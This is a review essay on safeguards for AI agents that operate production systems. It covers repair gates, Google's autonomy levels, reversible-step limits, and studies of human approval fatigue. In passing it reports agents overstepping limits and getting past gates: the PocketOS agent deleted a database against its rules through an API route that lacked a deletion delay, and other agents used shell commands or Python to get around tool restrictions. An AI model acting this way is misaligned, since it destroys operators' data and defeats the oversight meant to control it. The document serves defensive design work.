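During an outage, the agent's repair may be urgent and its diagnosis doubtful at the same time. Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, built a gate called GuardedAct for this situation. It tries each proposed repair on a simplified copy of the system and estimates the blast radius, *B*, from the services that slow down or fail. It then computes a score called rollback confidence:

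*RC* = 1 − (*B* / *B*ₘₐₓ) × (1 − *r*),

where *B*ₘₐₓ is the largest blast radius among the repairs under consideration and *r* is how easily someone can reverse that type of action. Cai and colleagues set *r* at 0.90 for returning to an earlier configuration and 0.10 for a restart. By default, the agent may proceed alone if the score is at least 0.6. Otherwise, a person has to review the repair.

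The formula has two weaknesses. A return to an earlier configuration always scores at least 0.90, so it passes no matter how many services it would disrupt. The formula also compares a repair only with the alternatives in the same incident, so the least dangerous candidate may run without review even if every candidate is dangerous. A restart, for example, passes if its blast radius is less than about 44 percent of the worst candidate's.

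In 500 trials with injected faults on a small test application, GuardedAct restored health within five minutes 87.4 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent for a language model acting directly. Its repairs damaged 5.2 percent of previously healthy services, down from 25.6 percent when the model acted directly. The simulation added about 8 seconds per action. The model was roughly as capable as GPT-4, so a current one would probably do less damage without GuardedAct.

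When Cai and colleagues made the gate stricter by raising its threshold from 0.3 to 0.9, the rate of harm fell from 12 percent to under 2 percent, but recovery fell from 94 to 65 percent and the share of actions sent to people rose from 5 to 80 percent. In another of their tests, removing the gate entirely lowered recovery by 14 to 20 points, which is hard to reconcile with the first test, where loosening the gate raised recovery. The experiments therefore support having some check, but not a particular threshold.

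Stopping an agent partway can also cause harm. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (Bhatia and Neuman, 2026) describes an assistant that pays a deposit on a flat and then receives an improper request for the tenant's full bank history. A security monitor correctly halts the job, and the tenant loses the deposit. A gate that lets an agent shut down the shop's old servers but blocks it from starting new ones leaves the shop offline. Checking the whole plan before the first step is safer. If the gate still has to stop the agent midway, Bhatia and Neuman want it to give the user a short summary of what is finished, undone, pending and irreversible, so the user can choose which loss to accept.

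Operators can avoid much of the conflict between speed and safety by preparing earlier. If the shop's provider already takes hourly snapshots, the agent can restore a recent one and doesn't have to wait for a new one. The agent can also start a new snapshot while diagnosing the fault. In the example with an outage costing $2,000 a minute, cutting the wait from three minutes to two lowers the total cost to $4,020, which makes preparing worthwhile again.

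### Google's safeguards for operations agents

Google combines previews, live risk assessment and human approval. It requires any system or API that an agent will use to support a dry-run mode, so that the agent, the safety software and any human reviewer can see the likely outcome and blast radius before anything changes. Agents have their own identities, separate from those of the engineers who built them, and receive permissions only when they need them. Limits on how often an agent can act stop runaway loops. Papapanagiotou and colleagues also say the underlying tools must not be able to take down production on their own, whoever calls them.

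How much an agent may do depends on its autonomy level:

| Level | Investigates | Approves a change | Carries it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, manual | Human | Human | Human |
| L1, assisted | Automation | Human | Human |
| L2, partial | Automation | Human | Automation |
| L3, high | Automation | Automation, for well-defined cases | Automation |
| L4, full | Automation | Automation | Automation, including new kinds of incident |

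An agent that makes changes starts at L2 and moves up only for specific kinds of incident, after its proposals have matched answers that human experts verified. The match has to be exact. For example, if the right repair is to roll back a specific version of a specific program, the agent gets no credit for suggesting only "a rollback". Google repeats these tests nightly on recent incidents, which gives it a better estimate of *p* than any public collection of incidents could.

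Google's agent for responding to alerts, AI Operator, works at L3 for minor incidents and at L2 for critical operations. It cannot change production directly. A change goes through a separate control system called Actus:

1. AI Operator investigates the alert and chooses a repair from an approved list, such as draining traffic or adding capacity.
2. Actus turns the request into a concrete plan.
3. Before execution, Actus performs a dry run, confirms that the action relates to an open incident and checks for other actions in progress.
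4. If the agent has asked to act alone but the risk score is high or production looks abnormal, Actus lowers the request to L2 and asks an engineer to approve it.
5. After the change, Actus monitors the system to see whether the repair worked.

Engineers also have a "Red Button" that can pause every agent action in progress, block new ones or withdraw L3 permission everywhere.

The agent falls back to human approval when the system is in trouble, which is also when delays do the most harm. Google can defend this with the same decision rule, because in an unfamiliar situation an agent is more likely to be wrong and its mistakes do more damage. Still, if an engineer takes ten minutes to respond, the outage lasts ten minutes longer.

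None of these safeguards requires the agent to save state before it acts. This matters less for Google's approved repairs, since engineers can usually send traffic back or remove added capacity, but it would be a serious gap for an agent that deletes disks or changes database schemas. Papapanagiotou and colleagues say AI Operator has handled thousands of incidents but don't report how often it made one worse.

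### Limiting agents to reversible steps

*SENTINEL-RL* (Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild, 2026) proposes fixed limits on what an agent may do when responding to intruders on a company's network. The agent may gather information freely, and it may take reversible steps, such as quarantining a mailbox, after a second program checks its evidence. Irreversible steps, such as wiping data, always need a human analyst's approval. The agent must also write a rollback script for every action it proposes, which the analyst can run with one click.

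Google's boundary depends on the state of production, while SENTINEL-RL's depends on the type of action. A boundary based on action type is easier to audit, but only if the types are clearly defined. Vallabhaneni and colleagues list disconnecting a computer from the network as irreversible, although someone can usually reconnect it. They seem to have included it because it is disruptive, which is a reasonable basis for asking a person for approval but doesn't make the step irreversible. Their description of the system's architecture is stricter and requires human approval for every infrastructure change.

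A rollback script also can't restore wiped data unless someone has saved a copy. Vallabhaneni and colleagues tested how accurately and quickly the system recognised recorded attacks, but did not test the scripts.

The harm from waiting is especially clear in security work, because an intruder can reach more computers while the analyst decides. SENTINEL-RL's median response time of 6.3 seconds runs only until its recommendation appears on the analyst's screen, so it excludes the time the analyst takes to decide. If the analyst is asleep, the strictest rule may give the intruder more time.

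### What human approval catches

Anthropic found that users approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show that users are careless. To test whether they are, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped it only 13.6 percent of the time, and the rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. A separate model that checks each command blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

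The testers worked in an artificial environment and had nothing to lose, so engineers guarding a real database may do better. Anthropic also used the study to justify making its automated reviewer the default. But the gap is large, and other evidence supports the finding. A third of the practitioners Salerno and colleagues surveyed said they had become less careful with permission requests over time, and people may well underreport this.

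An obvious remedy is to ask for approval less often. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans the agent presents for approval and 3 percent of individual requests. Plans and commands differ in many ways, but this at least suggests that people read some requests closely. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 77 percent of respondents said they checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully than others.

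However, people do not necessarily take more care when they receive fewer approval requests. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated agent through 18 everyday actions, 7 of which went beyond the task. Some participants decided whether to approve each action individually. Others first set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

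The standing rules reduced the average number of requests from 18 to about 11, but people using them blocked 20 percentage points less overreach. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which put off most of the decisions. People had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead under standing rules. Engineers may behave differently, but a rule to ask a human before deleting could fail in the same way.

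Requests could also be more informative. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most products show only the command, on a single line. Salerno and colleagues recommend that requests state whether and how the action can be rolled back. In the shop's case, "Delete vol-7, 1,000 GB, last written 40 seconds ago, no snapshot" would be much harder to approve without thinking than the command alone.

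Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, because its automated reviewer also makes mistakes. Its results suggest that a saved copy is still necessary even with this review. Human approval is most useful for actions that no preparation can reverse, such as publishing customers' data, as long as approval requests are rare.

### Instructions and gates

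The simplest way to require an undo is to write the requirement into the agent's instructions. PocketOS's agent was given written rules and later admitted to breaking them. Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, quotes the rule the agent cited: "NEVER run destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asks. Read literally, this rule covers Git commands but not deleting a disk at a cloud provider. An instruction can therefore fail because the agent ignores it or because its author did not foresee the command.

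An agent can also lose an instruction during a long session, because its context is limited and the software around it compresses older material to make space. Zhong and colleagues found 56 reports in which the model did not follow an instruction. The agent ignored the instruction in 38 and had lost it from its context in 28, with some overlap. A better model may ignore fewer instructions, but it still can't follow one that is missing from its context.

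A gate does not depend on the agent's memory or cooperation, but it has to cover every route to the resource. Many coding agents check the text of commands, so an agent that can't run the usual delete command can still delete the file with a line of Python. In 77 of the 290 reports, agents used shell commands to get around limits on their built-in tools. One engineer told Salerno and colleagues that an agent stopped asking after several refusals and found another way to continue. PocketOS's agent likewise used an API route that lacked Railway's deletion delay.

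The provider is in the best position to enforce minimum protection because every deletion passes through its systems. But it can't tell which disk holds six years of orders and which holds scratch files, so the operator has to label important resources and set longer deletion delays for them. The agent can prepare the undo, but the gate that approves deletions should verify it independently. For example, the gate could block the deletion of a volume until the provider's own records show a completed snapshot that the agent has no permission to remove.

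The undo requirement needs an exception for emergencies, but the agent should not be able to grant itself one, because an agent trying to finish a repair could claim that almost any repair is too urgent to wait. The operator can define the exception in advance. For example, it might allow a restart without a snapshot when the checkout has been down for two minutes, but never a deletion without one.

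### Whether an easy undo encourages carelessness

If mistakes become easy to reverse, people may try less hard to avoid them. Bhatia and Neuman compare this to the long-running debate over whether seat belts lead people to drive less carefully. They worry mainly about developers, who want to interrupt users less and may let an agent act on weaker evidence because they expect an automatic undo to reverse its mistakes. The developer gets a smoother product while someone else bears the consequences of the failed attempts. Bhatia and Neuman call this a hypothesis, and nobody has measured it in working systems.

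The closest evidence is a survey by Salerno and colleagues, in which 82 percent of respondents were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. Three interviewees also said they paid less attention there. This shows that people relax when they feel protected, but not that they cause more harm overall. Checking less carefully is reasonable when a mistake would actually do less harm.

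In the earlier example, a 1 percent chance of losing $500,000 gives an expected loss of $5,000 without an undo. With an undo that always works, each mistake costs $5,000, so carelessness would cancel the benefit only if every operation were a mistake. If the undo works only 60 percent of the time, the average mistake costs $203,000, and carelessness cancels the benefit once the chance of a mistake reaches about 2.5 percent. People who trust an unreliable undo could therefore end up worse off than if they had none, which is a strong reason to test restores regularly.

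Bhatia and Neuman propose permanently recording every rollback against the agent that made it necessary, even when the undo worked perfectly, much as aviation programmes record near misses. Repeated rollbacks would lower the agent's reputation score, so other systems would trust it less. But a penalty might discourage a team from rolling back promptly, since the team could protect its agent's score by patching the fault instead. Keeping the record without an automatic penalty would avoid this and still give the operator a count of how often its agent goes wrong.
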